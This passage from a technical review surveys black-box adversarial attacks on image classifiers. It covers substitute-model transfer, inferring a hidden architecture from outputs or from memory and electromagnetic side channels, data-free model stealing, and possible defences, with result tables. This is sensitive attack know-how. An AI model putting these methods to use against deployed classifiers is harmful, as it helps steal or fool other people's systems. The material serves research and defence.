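In the nine-design comparison, a fully connected substitute may have transferred badly because it learned less from its queries, because its queries were less informative, or both. Training all nine designs on the same queries would separate these effects.

Results from Juuti and colleagues suggest that the choice of queries could greatly affect how often attacks transfer. When they kept the architecture the same but replaced the gradient steps with random changes in brightness, the untargeted transfer rate on digits fell from 77% to 27%, a bigger drop than any in the nine-design comparison. The substitute's agreement with the target's labels fell only from 96% to 89%.

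### Accuracy as a guide to transfer

An attacker with several trained substitutes would like to predict which will transfer best without testing adversarial examples on the target. Accuracy looks like a good predictor in the nine-design table. The correlation between accuracy after six rounds and transfer rate is about 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

Most of that correlation comes from differences between groups of designs. The copy of the target had the highest accuracy and transfer rate, and the three designs without convolution had the lowest. Among the other five convolutional designs, the correlation was slightly negative, and among the three without convolution, the most accurate one transferred worst. After two rounds of training, the copy of the target was by far the least accurate substitute, so an attacker who dropped the least accurate design at that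 point would have dropped the one that later transferred best.

Accuracy did not predict transfer among the traffic sign substitutes. Their accuracy differed because they started with different amounts of data, whereas accuracy in the nine-design test differed because of the architecture. Accuracy may predict transfer when the differences come from one of these sources but not the other.

Agreement with the target's labels, which the attacker can measure without knowing the correct answers, has the same weakness. In tests by Juuti and colleagues, a substitute at least as complex as the target almost always agreed with it well, while a simpler one agreed less. Extra complexity did not improve transfer in the same way. Picking a substitute much more powerful than the target, which Bhambri and colleagues described as common practice, therefore makes more sense for stealing a classifier's predictions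 than for fooling it.

On traffic signs, the goals of agreement and transfer conflicted. When Juuti and colleagues replaced gradient-based queries with random colour changes, agreement rose from 39.6% to 63.9%, but the targeted transfer rate fell from 59.3% to 9.5%. *Army of Thieves* (2023) reports a similar mismatch for a larger image network, ResNet-34. Substitutes with other architectures had high accuracy and agreed well with the target, but their adversarial examples transferred poorly.

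Adversarial examples are guaranteed to transfer if the substitute agrees exactly with the target on every input. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) recovered networks' weights to within rounding error, and every adversarial example transferred. Substitutes trained on a few thousand labels are far from exact agreement.

### Transfer between different kinds of model

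The companion paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning*, extended the comparison beyond neural networks. On MNIST, it tested deep networks, logistic regression, support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers. Support vector machines separate classes by the widest margin they can. Decision trees apply a series of yes-or-no tests to individual pixels, and nearest-neighbour classifiers give each image the label of the most similar training image.

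The researchers first trained five models of each kind on separate sets of 10,000 images and measured how often adversarial examples transferred between models of the same kind. More than 94% transferred between logistic regression models. The lowest rate between deep networks was about 49%, although all five had the same architecture. Matching the target's architecture therefore does not guarantee success when the training data differ.

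They then trained one model of each kind on the same 50,000 images and measured transfer between every pair. They also attacked an ensemble that output the label most of the five models chose. Decision trees were the easiest to fool, with transfer rates between 47.20% and 89.29% depending on which model the examples were made on. The deep network was the hardest, with rates between 0.82% and 38.27%.

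Examples made on logistic regression transferred surprisingly widely, fooling the support vector machine 91.43% of the time, the decision tree 87.42% and the ensemble 44.14%. They fooled every target except the deep network more often than examples made on the deep network did. The comparison is less fair to examples made on the decision tree, because the attack on trees changes only the pixels needed to reach a different branch. Its average total change was 1.05%, compared with 11.5% for the other attacks.

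All the models in this matrix had learned from the same correctly labelled images, which most attackers lack. The researchers therefore also trained substitutes on the target's answers to queries, starting from 100 images. The table shows how often each substitute's labels matched the target's after nine rounds of the version of the algorithm that periodically reverses its steps.

| Target | Deep network substitute | Logistic regression substitute |
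|---|---|---|
| Deep network | 89.28% | 69.20% |
| Logistic regression | 89.16% | 84.01% |
| Support vector machine | 83.79% | 82.19% |
| Nearest neighbours | 85.67% | 71.02% |
| Decision tree | 61.10% | 34.14% |

From these results, *Transferability in Machine Learning* concludes that deep networks and logistic regression can both substitute for every kind of classifier tested except decision trees. That exception is based on how well the substitutes' labels matched the targets'. Decision trees were the hardest to match, but this may not protect them from attack, because they were also the easiest to fool with examples made on other models. The paper does not report how often examples made on the query-trained substitutes would have fooled them.

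Support vector machines made poor substitutes. One matched 79.80% of the labels of another support vector machine, but only about 12% of those of the deep network or the logistic regression model, which is close to guessing among ten digits. The reason is probably not a limit on what the model can represent, because the support vector machines in this study computed one weighted sum per class, just as logistic regression does, and logistic regression substitutes did far better. The two differed in their training method and their rule for generating queries, and the researchers suggested trying other rules before ruling out support vector machines as substitutes.

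### When a simple substitute is enough

Logistic regression takes little compute to train and needs few queries. In the companion study, its agreement with the target stopped improving after about four rounds, or 1,600 queries, while that of deep networks kept improving. It can also be the better choice when the target is simple, as it was against Amazon's classifier after 800 queries. In the tests by Juuti and colleagues, the one-layer substitute fooled the one-layer target almost every time but did badly against all the other targets. *Marich* (2023) similarly reports that a logistic regression copy of a convolutional digit classifier was less accurate than a convolutional copy.

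A more recent experiment had a less predictable result because the targets were far more complex than any of the substitutes. Li (2026), in *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, attacked large language models that sorted network connections into normal traffic and several types of attack. A program turned each connection's measurements, such as the number of bytes sent, into a short text for the model to read. The attacker could change only the measurements under the sender's direct control, between 14 and 27 per dataset. The attacker trained the substitute on public, labelled data and sent the target no queries.

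Li compared three substitutes: logistic regression, a neural network and XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Li attacked with projected gradient descent, using an estimated gradient because decision trees have no gradient to compute. Across eight combinations of dataset and language model, the average success rates were almost identical, at 0.505 for logistic regression, 0.496 for the neural network and 0.501 for XGBoost. These rates cover only inputs the target classified correctly before the attack.

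The substitutes differed more in individual cases than on average, and not always in the same direction. On one dataset of traffic from connected devices, attacks built with the trees fooled a language model 59.4% of the time, compared with 40.4% for logistic regression. On an older dataset, logistic regression reached 42.2% against another model and the trees only 30.3%. Each of the three substitutes was the best in at least two of the eight cases. The choice of substitute mattered for a particular target, but neither complexity nor any one design gave a consistent advantage.

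One possible explanation is that the language models were so fragile that an accurate gradient was unnecessary. Increasing ε from 0.01 to 0.50 raised their average error rate only from 27.4% to 28.9% on one dataset and from 70.9% to 75.6% on another. If a change fifty times larger adds so little error, its exact direction may not matter much either, and random changes to the same measurements might work nearly as well. But an attack that altered one measurement at a time almost never fooled the language models on the connected-device data, while changing many measurements together succeeded more than half the time.

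The tree-based substitute was much less effective against a conventional neural network trained on the same traffic data. Examples that fooled language models 29% to 69% of the time, depending on the dataset, fooled this network only 1% to 6% of the time on four of the five datasets. Li attributes this to poor transfer from trees to neural networks rather than to special robustness in the target. An attacker relying on label agreement would have expected the opposite result, because the network agreed with the trees on at least 72% of inputs, while the language models agreed with them on at most 68%.

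## Working out the hidden architecture before training

In the nine-design comparison, the best substitute had the same design as the target, but an attacker could have picked that design only by luck. Two groups of researchers have tried to infer the target's design instead. One predicted it from the target's responses to queries, and the other reconstructed it from the memory traffic of the hardware that ran the target. Both then attacked the target with substitutes of the inferred design and measured how much the information helped.

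### A classifier of classifiers

In *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks*, Oh, Augustin and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network, called a "metamodel", to recognise the designs of other classifiers from their outputs on a set of queries. Each of the metamodel's training examples is an entire trained network, labelled with its known design.

Oh and colleagues used MNIST digit classifiers, which took only about five minutes each to train. The classifiers differed in 12 attributes. Eight concerned the architecture, such as the number of convolutional layers, the size of their filters and the activation function, and four concerned the training, such as the amount of data and the optimisation algorithm. From 18,144 possible combinations, they trained 10,000 networks, discarded those with less than 98% accuracy, and grouped some of the rest into ensembles. This produced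 11,282 classifiers and took about 40 days of computing on a graphics processor (GPU). They trained the metamodel on 5,000 of the classifiers and tested it on 1,000 others.

In the simplest version, every classifier receives the same 100 ordinary digit images in the same order. It outputs ten probabilities per image, and the metamodel turns the resulting 1,000 numbers into 12 predictions. Accurate classifiers nearly always agree on the most likely digit, but they divide the remaining probability differently. Two networks may both label an image "7", while one ranks "1" second and the other ranks "9" second. These differences depend partly on the network's design. When the researchers plotted the outputs of 1,000 classifiers, the networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, clustered together.

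An attacker can learn more by crafting the queries. A program keeps the weights of the attacker's own networks fixed and uses their gradients to adjust an image's pixels until networks with different designs label it differently. For example, Oh and colleagues made an image that networks with max-pooling layers tend to label "1" and networks without them tend to label "0". Max-pooling shrinks an image by keeping only the largest value in each small patch. The attacker sends the image to the target and infers from the label whether the target uses max-pooling. With this one image, the inference was correct 94.8% of the time.

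The strongest version adjusts 100 images and the metamodel together. The table shows each version's average accuracy over the 12 attributes and its accuracy in predicting the number of convolutional layers alone.

| Queries | What the target returns | Average over 12 attributes | Number of convolutional layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (chance) | – | 34.9% | 33.3% |
| 100 ordinary images | Likeliest digit only | 39.5% | 38.9% |
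| 100 ordinary images | Least likely digit only | 54.4% | 48.9% |
| 100 ordinary images | Ranking of all ten digits | 69.7% | 63.0% |
| 100 ordinary images | All ten probabilities | 73.4% | 67.1% |
| One crafted image per attribute | Likeliest digit only | 52.7% | 54.5% |
| 100 crafted images | Score for every digit | 80.1% | 80.3% |

With ordinary images and label-only access, the metamodel did little better than guessing, because almost every classifier returned the correct digit. The least likely digit was more informative, since classifiers agree on it less. With crafted images, the metamodel reached 52.7% accuracy from labels alone, so hiding the probabilities does not fully hide the design. The crafted images do not look like digits, so an operator who inspects incoming queries might notice them.

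The attack needs few queries. With ordinary images, accuracy levelled off at about 500 queries, whereas training the substitutes for MetaMind's classifier took 6,400 or more. Most of the work is in training the example networks, and accuracy was still rising when the metamodel was trained on 5,000 of them.

The example networks also have to resemble the target. Oh and colleagues tested this by training the metamodel on networks with two or three layers of each type and testing it on networks with four. With crafted queries, it kept about 81% of its advantage over chance on the other attributes, but it could not predict the depth because its training set contained no networks with four layers. Every network in the collection was also convolutional, so the experiment did not test whether an attacker can tell a convolutional target from a fully connected one. That difference had a large effect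 on transfer in the nine-design comparison. The activation function hardly affected transfer there, but it was among the attributes that the metamodel predicted best relative to chance.

### Identifying a family from 100 photographs

Training thousands of large image classifiers would have taken too much computation, so Oh and colleagues used 19 that were already trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They came from five architecture families: SqueezeNet, a lightweight design; VGG, a plain stack of convolutional layers; VGG with batch normalisation, which rescales values between layers; ResNet, which adds connections that skip layers; and DenseNet, which has many more such connections.

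In each trial, the researchers held out one network per family, trained a metamodel on the outputs of the other 14, and used it to predict the families of the held-out networks. It was right 90.4% of the time with 100 ordinary photographs as queries and 94.8% with 1,000. Guessing would have given 20%. These results are impressive for so few examples, but the conditions were favourable. Each held-out network had at least one closely related network among the examples, and all 19 had been trained on the same photographs. The metamodel could also only choose among the five families, so it would have misclassified a target from a sixth.

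### Transfer within and across families

Knowing the target's family helps an attacker only if adversarial examples transfer better within families than between them. To test this, Oh and colleagues used several networks at once to make adversarial examples, as Liu and colleagues had proposed. They used all but one of the networks in a family, then sent the examples to the network they had left out and to networks in the other families. They also made mixed examples, using one network from each of the five families. The attack was untargeted, and the table shows the percentage of photographs that the target misclassified.

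| Examples made on | SqueezeNet target | VGG target | VGG with batch norm. target | ResNet target | DenseNet target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 38 | 32 | 28 | 30 | 29 |
| SqueezeNet | 64 | 49 | 45 | 39 | 35 |
| VGG | 62 | 96 | 96 | 57 | 52 |
| VGG with batch norm. | 50 | 85 | 95 | 47 | 44 |
| ResNet | 64 | 72 | 78 | 87 | 77 |
| DenseNet | 58 | 63 | 70 | 76 | 90 |
| One from each family | 70 | 93 | 93 | 75 | 80 |

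Oh and colleagues compared the figures along each row and concluded that attacks transfer better within a family. An attacker has one target and several possible substitutes, so comparing down each column is more useful. The columns clearly support the conclusion for ResNet and DenseNet targets. But against VGGs with batch normalisation, plain VGGs did slightly better than the target's own family, and against SqueezeNets, ResNets did as well as SqueezeNets. The two VGG families are so similar that treating them as separate makes transfer across families look better.

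Other studies of ImageNet classifiers found the same tendency. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 networks using an untargeted attack with many steps. Transfer rates were close to 100% between VGGs of different depths, among ResNets and among DenseNets, but could be much lower between families. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018), more than 90% of examples transferred between two VGG networks, nearly twice the rate for examples made on any other design. Attacks with many steps usually beat single-step attacks, especially between similar networks, but they did worse when examples made on VGGs were used against ResNets or DenseNets. An attacker who knows the target's family can therefore choose a better attack as well as a better substitute.

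*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* also suggests using the pattern in reverse, by sending examples made for each family to the target and inferring its architecture from the ones that fool it most often. This would need only labels, so it might work where the metamodel with ordinary images nearly failed. However, transfer is not always symmetric. In the same study, examples made on a VGG transferred well to an Inception network, but examples made on the Inception network did not transfer well to VGG. A target fooled by VGG examples is therefore not necessarily a VGG.

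Adversarial examples can transfer poorly between two networks of the same family if the networks were trained by different methods. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) compared networks trained on labelled images with networks trained by other methods, including contrastive learning, which teaches a network to match altered copies of the same picture. Examples transferred well between different architectures trained on labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when both were ResNet-50s. All 19 networks in the experiment by Oh and colleagues were trained on labelled ImageNet photographs, so their matrix shows the effect of family only when the type of training is the same.

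*BlackboxBench* (2023) tested all 144 pairings of 12 networks from four families, including recent ones. Every network was vulnerable to examples from its own family. Transfer rates between families varied widely, and the division between convolutional networks and transformers did not explain them. The study concludes that architectural similarity does not reliably predict transfer. It proposes instead comparing the perturbations that mislead each model, and its measure of their difference closely followed the transfer rates. Computing this measure requires querying the target, whereas an attacker who knows the target's family can choose a substitute before any attack.

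### How much the predicted family helped

Oh and colleagues then combined the two steps. They predicted the target's family, made adversarial examples on networks from that family, and compared the results with those of the mixed attack:

| What the attacker knew | Networks used for the attack | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | One from each family | 82.2% |
| Predicted family | Others in the predicted family | 85.7% |
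| True family | Others in the true family | 86.2% |
| Everything | The target itself | 100% |

The prediction raised misclassification by 3.5 percentage points, which is three or four more mistakes per target on the sample of 100 photographs. A rate near 82% measured on 100 independent images has a standard error of about 4 points. Averaging over several targets and using the same photographs for both attacks would reduce the uncertainty in the comparison, but Oh and colleagues give no margin of error. Such a small sample can also be unrepresentative. Without any attack, the DenseNets misclassified 29% of the photographs, whereas the error rates that the paper lists for the four networks average about 24%.

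On average, targets from the five families misclassified about 31% of the photographs without an attack, which inflates all the rates but does not explain the gain. If all those mistakes persisted under attack, the mixed attack overturned about 74% of the correct answers, and the attack with the predicted family overturned about 79%.

The benefit of knowing the family also varied greatly between targets. Compared with the mixed attack, substitutes from the true family raised misclassification by 12 points for ResNets and 10 for DenseNets, but by only 3 for VGGs and 2 for VGGs with batch normalisation. For SqueezeNets, they lowered it by 6 points. The SqueezeNet family had only two members, so excluding the target left one substitute, while the mixed attack used five. The number of substitutes may have mattered as much in that case as their design.

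Wrong predictions weakened the attack only slightly. The misclassification rate with the predicted family was within half a percentage point of the rate with the true one, although examples made on the wrong family averaged only 61%. If the metamodel's mistakes had been spread evenly over the other families, they would have lowered the rate by more than a point, so it probably confused mostly families that were good substitutes for each other, such as the two kinds of VGG.

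### When the target's training data are unknown

In all these tests, the attacker's example networks were trained on the same dataset as the target. In *DREAM*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) instead trained example networks on cartoons and used the method of Oh and colleagues to predict nine attributes of networks trained on other kinds of images as well as cartoons. Average accuracy was about 80% when the targets were also trained on cartoons. It fell to about 40% when they were trained on photographs or sketches of the same kinds of object, where guessing would have given 39.8%.

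Li and colleagues' method requires only the target's list of classes and its probabilities. The attacker collects images of those classes in several styles and trains a set of example networks on each style. A network called the generator condenses each example network's outputs into a shorter list of features. The attacker trains other networks, called discriminators, to identify from these features which style the example network was trained on, and trains the generator to prevent this. The remaining features should reflect the example network's design more than its training data, and a metamodel uses them to predict the attributes.

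Li and colleagues tested this method on three styles of picture and four sets of handwritten digits, each time leaving the target's dataset out of the examples. Its average accuracy was 48% to 57%, which was 3 to 8 points higher than that of an ordinary metamodel trained on the same mixture of datasets (43% to 50%). It was still poor at predicting some of the attributes an attacker would most want to know, such as the number of convolutional layers, which it got right 38% to 44% of the time (chance was 33%). It was much better at detecting batch normalisation, with 60% to 91% accuracy (chance was 50%). For a set of vision transformers, it averaged 47.2% (chance was 27.9%).

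Even this partial information seemed useful for copying a model. Li and colleagues used an existing method that generates its own queries to copy a digit classifier that was 86.4% accurate. The copy reached 45.9% accuracy with a random design, 62.8% with the inferred design and 68.5% with the target's own design. These figures are for one target, so the random design may have been an unlucky choice. They also measure the copy's accuracy, which is a poor guide to how well its adversarial examples transfer.

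The method requires a lot of computation. Training 13,000 example networks for one group of datasets took about 45 days of GPU time. An attacker could instead use that time to train several substitutes and keep the best, as Papernot and colleagues suggested.

### Recovering the layout from memory traffic

An attacker who possesses a device running the target model may be able to learn the model's design without relying on its outputs. While a neural network runs, the processor continually exchanges data with memory, and different types of layer produce different patterns of traffic. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*, used these patterns to reconstruct the sequence of layers, the connections between them and their approximate sizes. Encrypting the data would not prevent the attack, because the attacker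 does not have to read it. An attacker who recovers the design from one device can use it against every other device that runs the same model.

A single layer is often hard to identify from its traffic, but designers combine layers in conventional ways, so the neighbouring layers help to identify it. Hu and colleagues therefore borrowed a technique from speech recognition, which uses the surrounding words to resolve an unclear one. They trained their system on thousands of randomly generated networks, so the examples did not have to include the target's family. The predicted sequence of layers differed from the true one by less than 7% for several ResNets and by about 13% for NASNet, a more complex design.

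Hu, Liang and colleagues used ResNet18, a ResNet with 18 main layers, as their main test case. Their system recovered the network's layout with two small mistakes, a missing normalisation layer and an extra activation. It could not determine all the layer sizes exactly, so several versions of the network remained possible. According to *DeepSniffer*, a later version of the paper, they picked four of these versions at random as substitutes. All four differed slightly from the target.

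Hu and colleagues ran a targeted attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs from ten classes and made each adversarial example on four substitutes at once, following the method of Liu and colleagues. Only the choice of substitutes changed:

| Four substitutes | Targeted success rate |
|---|---|
| Mixed: SqueezeNet, Inception, AlexNet and DenseNet | 14.6% |
| VGG family | 18.1% |
| DenseNet family | 25.5% |
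| Other ResNets (34, 50, 101 and 152 layers) | 43% |
| Recovered ResNet18 layout | 75.9% |

In another test with a single pair of classes, the researchers randomly chose sets of four substitutes from the standard designs. These sets succeeded 17% of the time on average, and the best reached 34%. Every set that succeeded more than 20% of the time included a ResNet.

Hu and colleagues only emulated the interception of a physical device's traffic. They used a profiler, a tool from the chip maker Nvidia that reports how a program uses the processor and memory. The experiment therefore shows what an attacker could infer from such measurements, but not how easily they could obtain them. The system tolerated imperfect data. Its average error in identifying layers rose from 8% to 16% with random noise of up to 30% in the recorded traffic volumes.

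Xiao, Feng and colleagues, in *Peering Inside the Black Box*, provide stronger evidence that hardware leaks are a practical problem. They measured the electromagnetic signals that five consumer GPUs emitted while running neural networks. Their system worked from up to six metres away, even through walls. It separated the layers with 97.6% accuracy and estimated their settings with 94.0% accuracy. They also report that the reconstructed designs made black-box attacks more effective.

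### Protections and their costs

Hu and colleagues discuss several ways to hide a model's layout from someone watching the memory traffic. The most thorough is oblivious RAM, which disguises the memory addresses a program uses so that an observer cannot tell when it returns to the same data. Hu and colleagues consider this impractical for GPUs because it can increase memory bandwidth use up to tenfold, and a GPU's speed depends heavily on bandwidth.

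An option with less overhead is to add dummy reads and writes. The noise test suggests that random dummy traffic would give little protection, because the system still identified most layers correctly. Hu and colleagues think it might help more to fake the pattern that appears when one layer reads another's output, since the attack uses this pattern to work out how the layers connect.

Operators could also change the software that converts a network into instructions for the processor. The attack depends on learning how standard software does this, so customising the software or changing how it schedules the work might make the traffic harder to interpret. Hu and colleagues say such changes could reduce performance, but they did not test any, so both the protection and the effect on performance remain uncertain.

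None of these measures would stop the metamodel, which uses only the target's outputs. An operator could make it less accurate by returning fewer probabilities. In the MNIST experiment, returning one label instead of ten probabilities cut the metamodel's accuracy with ordinary images from 73.4% to 39.5%. But honest users would lose the probabilities too, and an attacker could still learn some attributes by using crafted images.

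### Why the recovered layout helped so much more

Predicting the family raised the success rate by 3.5 points in the ImageNet experiment, while recovering the layout of ResNet18 raised the success rate by more than 50 points over the best set of substitutes from outside the family. The experiments differed in several ways, most of which favoured a larger gain for Hu and colleagues.

One difference between the two studies is the type of attack. Oh and colleagues used an untargeted attack that already produced an 82.2% misclassification rate without knowledge of the target's architecture family, so knowing the family could add at most 17.8 points. Hu and colleagues used targeted attacks, which Liu and colleagues had found much harder to transfer. Their success rates started at between 14.6% and 25.5%, which left much more room for improvement. Targeted attacks probably also require a closer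 match between the substitute and the target, because the region of the chosen class must be in roughly the same place in both models.

The baselines also differed. The mixed attack in the ImageNet experiment included one network from every family, so it always included one from the target's own, which gave the attacker part of the benefit of knowing the family. The mixed set used by Hu and colleagues contained no ResNet.

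The most important difference is probably how much the attacker learned. Oh and colleagues predicted only the family, while Hu and colleagues recovered almost the whole design. The ResNet18 results separate the effect of knowing the family from that of knowing the layout. Replacing DenseNets with other ResNets, which requires knowing only the family, raised the success rate from 25.5% to 43%. Replacing the other ResNets with the recovered layout raised it by another 33 percentage points. Knowing the family eliminated about 23% of the failures that occurred with DenseNets, close to the 20% that the predicted family eliminated in the ImageNet experiment. Knowing the family may therefore have helped about as much in both cases.

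The extra 33 points show the advantage of a near-exact copy, but an attacker could have gained some of that advantage without observing memory traffic. ResNet18 is a public design, and the comparison set included every common ResNet except that one. An attacker who had identified the family could have tried ResNet18 along with the others and found a close match. Recovering the layout would be more valuable against a private design that isn't on any list, but Hu and colleagues ran their adversarial attack only on ResNet18.

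## Training an image substitute without the target's data

An attacker who has worked out the target's layout still needs images to train a substitute on. Papernot and colleagues started with about a hundred images of digits, and most of the other attackers described so far had images similar to the target's training data. Such images may be private or rare if the target classifies medical scans or faulty machine parts. In that case, the attacker can query the target with images of other things or train a program to generate the queries.

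### Querying with unrelated photographs

In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) assumed an attacker who does not know the target's architecture, its training data or even what its classes mean. The attacker sends the target ordinary photographs, records the probabilities it returns, and trains a substitute to reproduce them. The loss is the cross-entropy, −Σ pₖ log qₖ, where pₖ is the target's probability for class k and qₖ is the substitute's. A bird classifier given a photograph of a bus still divides its probability among the bird species, and the substitute can learn from those probabilities.

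The four targets were ResNet-34 networks that classified objects, birds, indoor scenes and the severity of diabetic eye disease. The table shows the accuracy of each target and of copies trained on different query images. The copies in the last two columns were trained on 60,000 randomly chosen photographs from ImageNet or OpenImages, another large public collection.

| Target's task | Target | Copy: target's own training images | Copy: ImageNet | Copy: OpenImages |
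|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 78.8% | 82.6% | 75.4% | 73.6% |
| 200 bird species | 76.5% | 70.3% | 68.0% | 65.6% |
| 67 indoor scenes | 74.9% | 74.4% | 66.5% | 69.9% |
| 5 grades of eye disease | 58.1% | 54.3% | 47.7% | 47.0% |

The copy trained on ImageNet photographs came within 9 percentage points of the target's accuracy on bird species, although only about 1% of those species are ImageNet classes. For eye disease, guessing among five equally common grades would give 20% accuracy, so the copy's result is less impressive than it looks. The copy's margin over that 20% was about 73% of the target's margin.

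Orekondy and colleagues also wrote a program that learns which kinds of photograph to send. It favours kinds for which the target gives confident and varied answers, or for which the substitute is still wrong. On birds, when the pool of 2.2 million images included the target's own training images, the program needed 10,000 queries to match the accuracy that random choice reached after 60,000. It helped much less with only unrelated photographs. Accuracy with ImageNet photographs rose from 68.0% to 69.7% on birds and fell from 47.7% to 44.6% on eye disease.

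Orekondy and colleagues used this attack to make a reasonable copy of an image analysis service for about $30, and researchers still use it as a standard test, as in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026). But its purpose is to copy a model's abilities, and these results measure the copy's accuracy, not how often adversarial examples made on the copy also fool the target. *D-ADD* (2025), a paper on defences, notes that substitutes trained with the Jacobian-based queries used against MetaMind are much less accurate than copies made this way.

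### How much the copy's architecture mattered

Orekondy and colleagues argue that an attacker who wants only a working copy does not need to infer the target's architecture. They recommend any reasonably complex network, such as a VGG or a ResNet, and report that copies performed well even when their architecture differed from the target's.

However, the copies also had the advantage of starting, like the targets, as networks already trained on ImageNet, so the two shared many learned features before the first query. In the table above, they also shared an architecture. *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), a survey, describes a later evaluation in which the attack worked across architectures as long as both networks had been pretrained. Juuti and colleagues likewise attribute part of such attacks' success to correlations between pretrained models.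 A target trained from scratch would be a harder test of whether the architecture matters.

### When unrelated images are not enough

In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) measured how the choice of query images affects the accuracy of the copied model. Their target classified CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, with 95.5% accuracy. Queries from CIFAR-100, which has other classes but comes from the same larger collection, produced a copy with 93.5% accuracy. Photographs of house numbers gave at most 66.6%, and MNIST digits 37.2%.

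Orekondy and colleagues had concluded that any large, diverse set of images would work. The two findings are compatible, since the sets of house numbers and digits are large but not diverse. The difficulty of the task also matters. When the target classified house numbers, Truong and colleagues trained a copy to over 84% accuracy by querying the target with random noise.

Data-free training, which was used for harder tasks, relies on a second network called a generator. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and the attacker sends that image to the target. The attacker trains the substitute to match the target's outputs on these images, and trains the generator to produce images on which the two models' outputs differ. As the substitute improves, the generator has to produce new images that still cause a difference. The images do not need to be recognisable to a person.

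Training the generator is difficult because the attacker has to know how the disagreement between the target and the substitute changes as the image changes. This depends on both models' gradients, and the attacker can compute only the substitute's.

### DaST: using only the substitute's gradient

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *DaST*, designed a data-free method specifically for making adversarial examples. It makes no attempt to estimate the target's gradient. If Δ is the disagreement between the target and the substitute on a generated image, the losses are:

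substitute: Δ

generator: e^(−Δ) + 0.2 · C

Δ measures how much the target and the substitute disagree. It is the cross-entropy between the target's label and the substitute's output if the attacker sees only labels, or the distance between the two models' output probabilities if the attacker sees probabilities. The generator's loss contains the term e^(−Δ), which equals 1 when the models agree perfectly and falls as they disagree more, so reducing the loss increases the disagreement.

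C prevents the generator from producing images of only a few classes. The generator has a separate branch for each class, and C is low when the images from a branch belong to that branch's class. Ideally the target would classify the images, but training on its output would require its gradient. Zhou and colleagues therefore use the substitute's classifications, assuming that the substitute will increasingly resemble the target.

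Ignoring the target's gradient loses no information when the target returns only labels. Almost any tiny change to an image leaves its label the same, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. Probabilities do change with the image, so ignoring their gradient loses some information about where the substitute and the target disagree, which the generator could have used.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a digit classifier hosted on Microsoft Azure. The table shows success rates for the basic iterative method, which is similar to projected gradient descent. The comparison substitute learned from the same kind of labelled images as the target.

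| Target | Attack | Substitute with real data | DaST, probabilities | DaST, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Untargeted | 85.70% | 96.36% | 64.61% |
| MNIST | Targeted | 37.83% | 57.22% | 29.18% |
| CIFAR-10 | Untargeted | 59.18% | 59.71% | 28.42% |
| CIFAR-10 | Targeted | 17.43% | 20.22% | 15.26% |
| Azure | Untargeted | 66.25% | 96.42% | 98.35% |
| Azure | Targeted | 19.31% | 50.21% | 71.15% |

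When the target returned probabilities, DaST matched or beat the substitute trained on real data in every row. This held on CIFAR-10 even though DaST's substitute classified only 25.15% of test images correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing. As in the traffic sign tests, a substitute's accuracy was a poor predictor of how well its adversarial examples transferred to the target.

Zhou and colleagues also varied the substitute's architecture. On CIFAR-10, with a VGG-16 as the target, untargeted success was 93.13% with a VGG-13 substitute, 59.71% with a ResNet-50 and 31.70% with a ResNet-18. They interpret this as showing that a simple substitute works best, but ResNet-18 is simpler than ResNet-50 and did worse. VGG-13 more likely did best because it belongs to the same family as the target. It also led clearly in targeted attacks, with 62.23% against 20.22% and 8.00% for the two ResNets.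 It did not lead in the untargeted single-step attack, where its success rate was only 6.87%. Its two untargeted rates, 93.13% and 6.87%, add up to exactly 100%, so one of them may be a reporting error.

The choice of substitute architecture mattered much less on MNIST. Untargeted attacks using substitutes with three, four and five convolutional layers succeeded 94.86%, 92.47% and 96.36% of the time. The four-layer substitute had the lowest rate, even though it had the same design as the target.

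### The price of having no data

The Azure target was an example from Microsoft's tutorial and was probably easy to attack. Its accuracy was 91.93%, about the same as that of the logistic regression classifier Papernot and colleagues had attacked at Amazon. DaST's success rate against the Azure target levelled off after 2 million queries when the target returned probabilities and after 20 million when it returned only labels. Papernot and colleagues had needed 6,400 queries or fewer for similar success against Amazon's classifier, though they started with 100 real digits.

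Twenty million queries is also a lot compared with direct search. In the same paper, a label-only search fooled the Azure classifier every time, using about 671 queries per image and changing the images about as much as DaST did. At that rate, DaST saves queries only for an attacker who wants to alter more than about 30,000 images. Zhou and colleagues argue that DaST's queries are harder to trace because each one is a different image, whereas a direct search sends many variants of the same image.

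### Estimating the gradient through a hidden target

Truong and colleagues instead estimate the missing gradient by querying the target. Their substitute and generator share one loss, which the substitute minimises and the generator maximises:

L = Σ |vᵢ − sᵢ|

Here vᵢ and sᵢ are the target's and the substitute's logits for class i, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. Distillation more often uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), which compares the models' probabilities pᵢ and qᵢ. When the models nearly agree, this divergence behaves like the square of the difference between them, so its slope shrinks towards zero and leaves the generator little gradient to learn from. The slope of an absolute difference does not shrink this way. On CIFAR-10, the substitute reached 76.7% accuracy with the divergence and 88.1% with the logit loss.

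Most services return probabilities, not logits, but an attacker can approximately recover the logits from them. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the logarithms of the probabilities equal the logits up to an unknown constant shared by all classes. Truong and colleagues found that the logits of their targets averaged almost exactly zero, so subtracting the mean of the logarithms removes the constant. If the target returns 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the logarithms are −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30, their mean is −1.42, and the recovered logits are about 1.07, −0.19 and −0.88. Without this correction, the substitute's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 73.2%.

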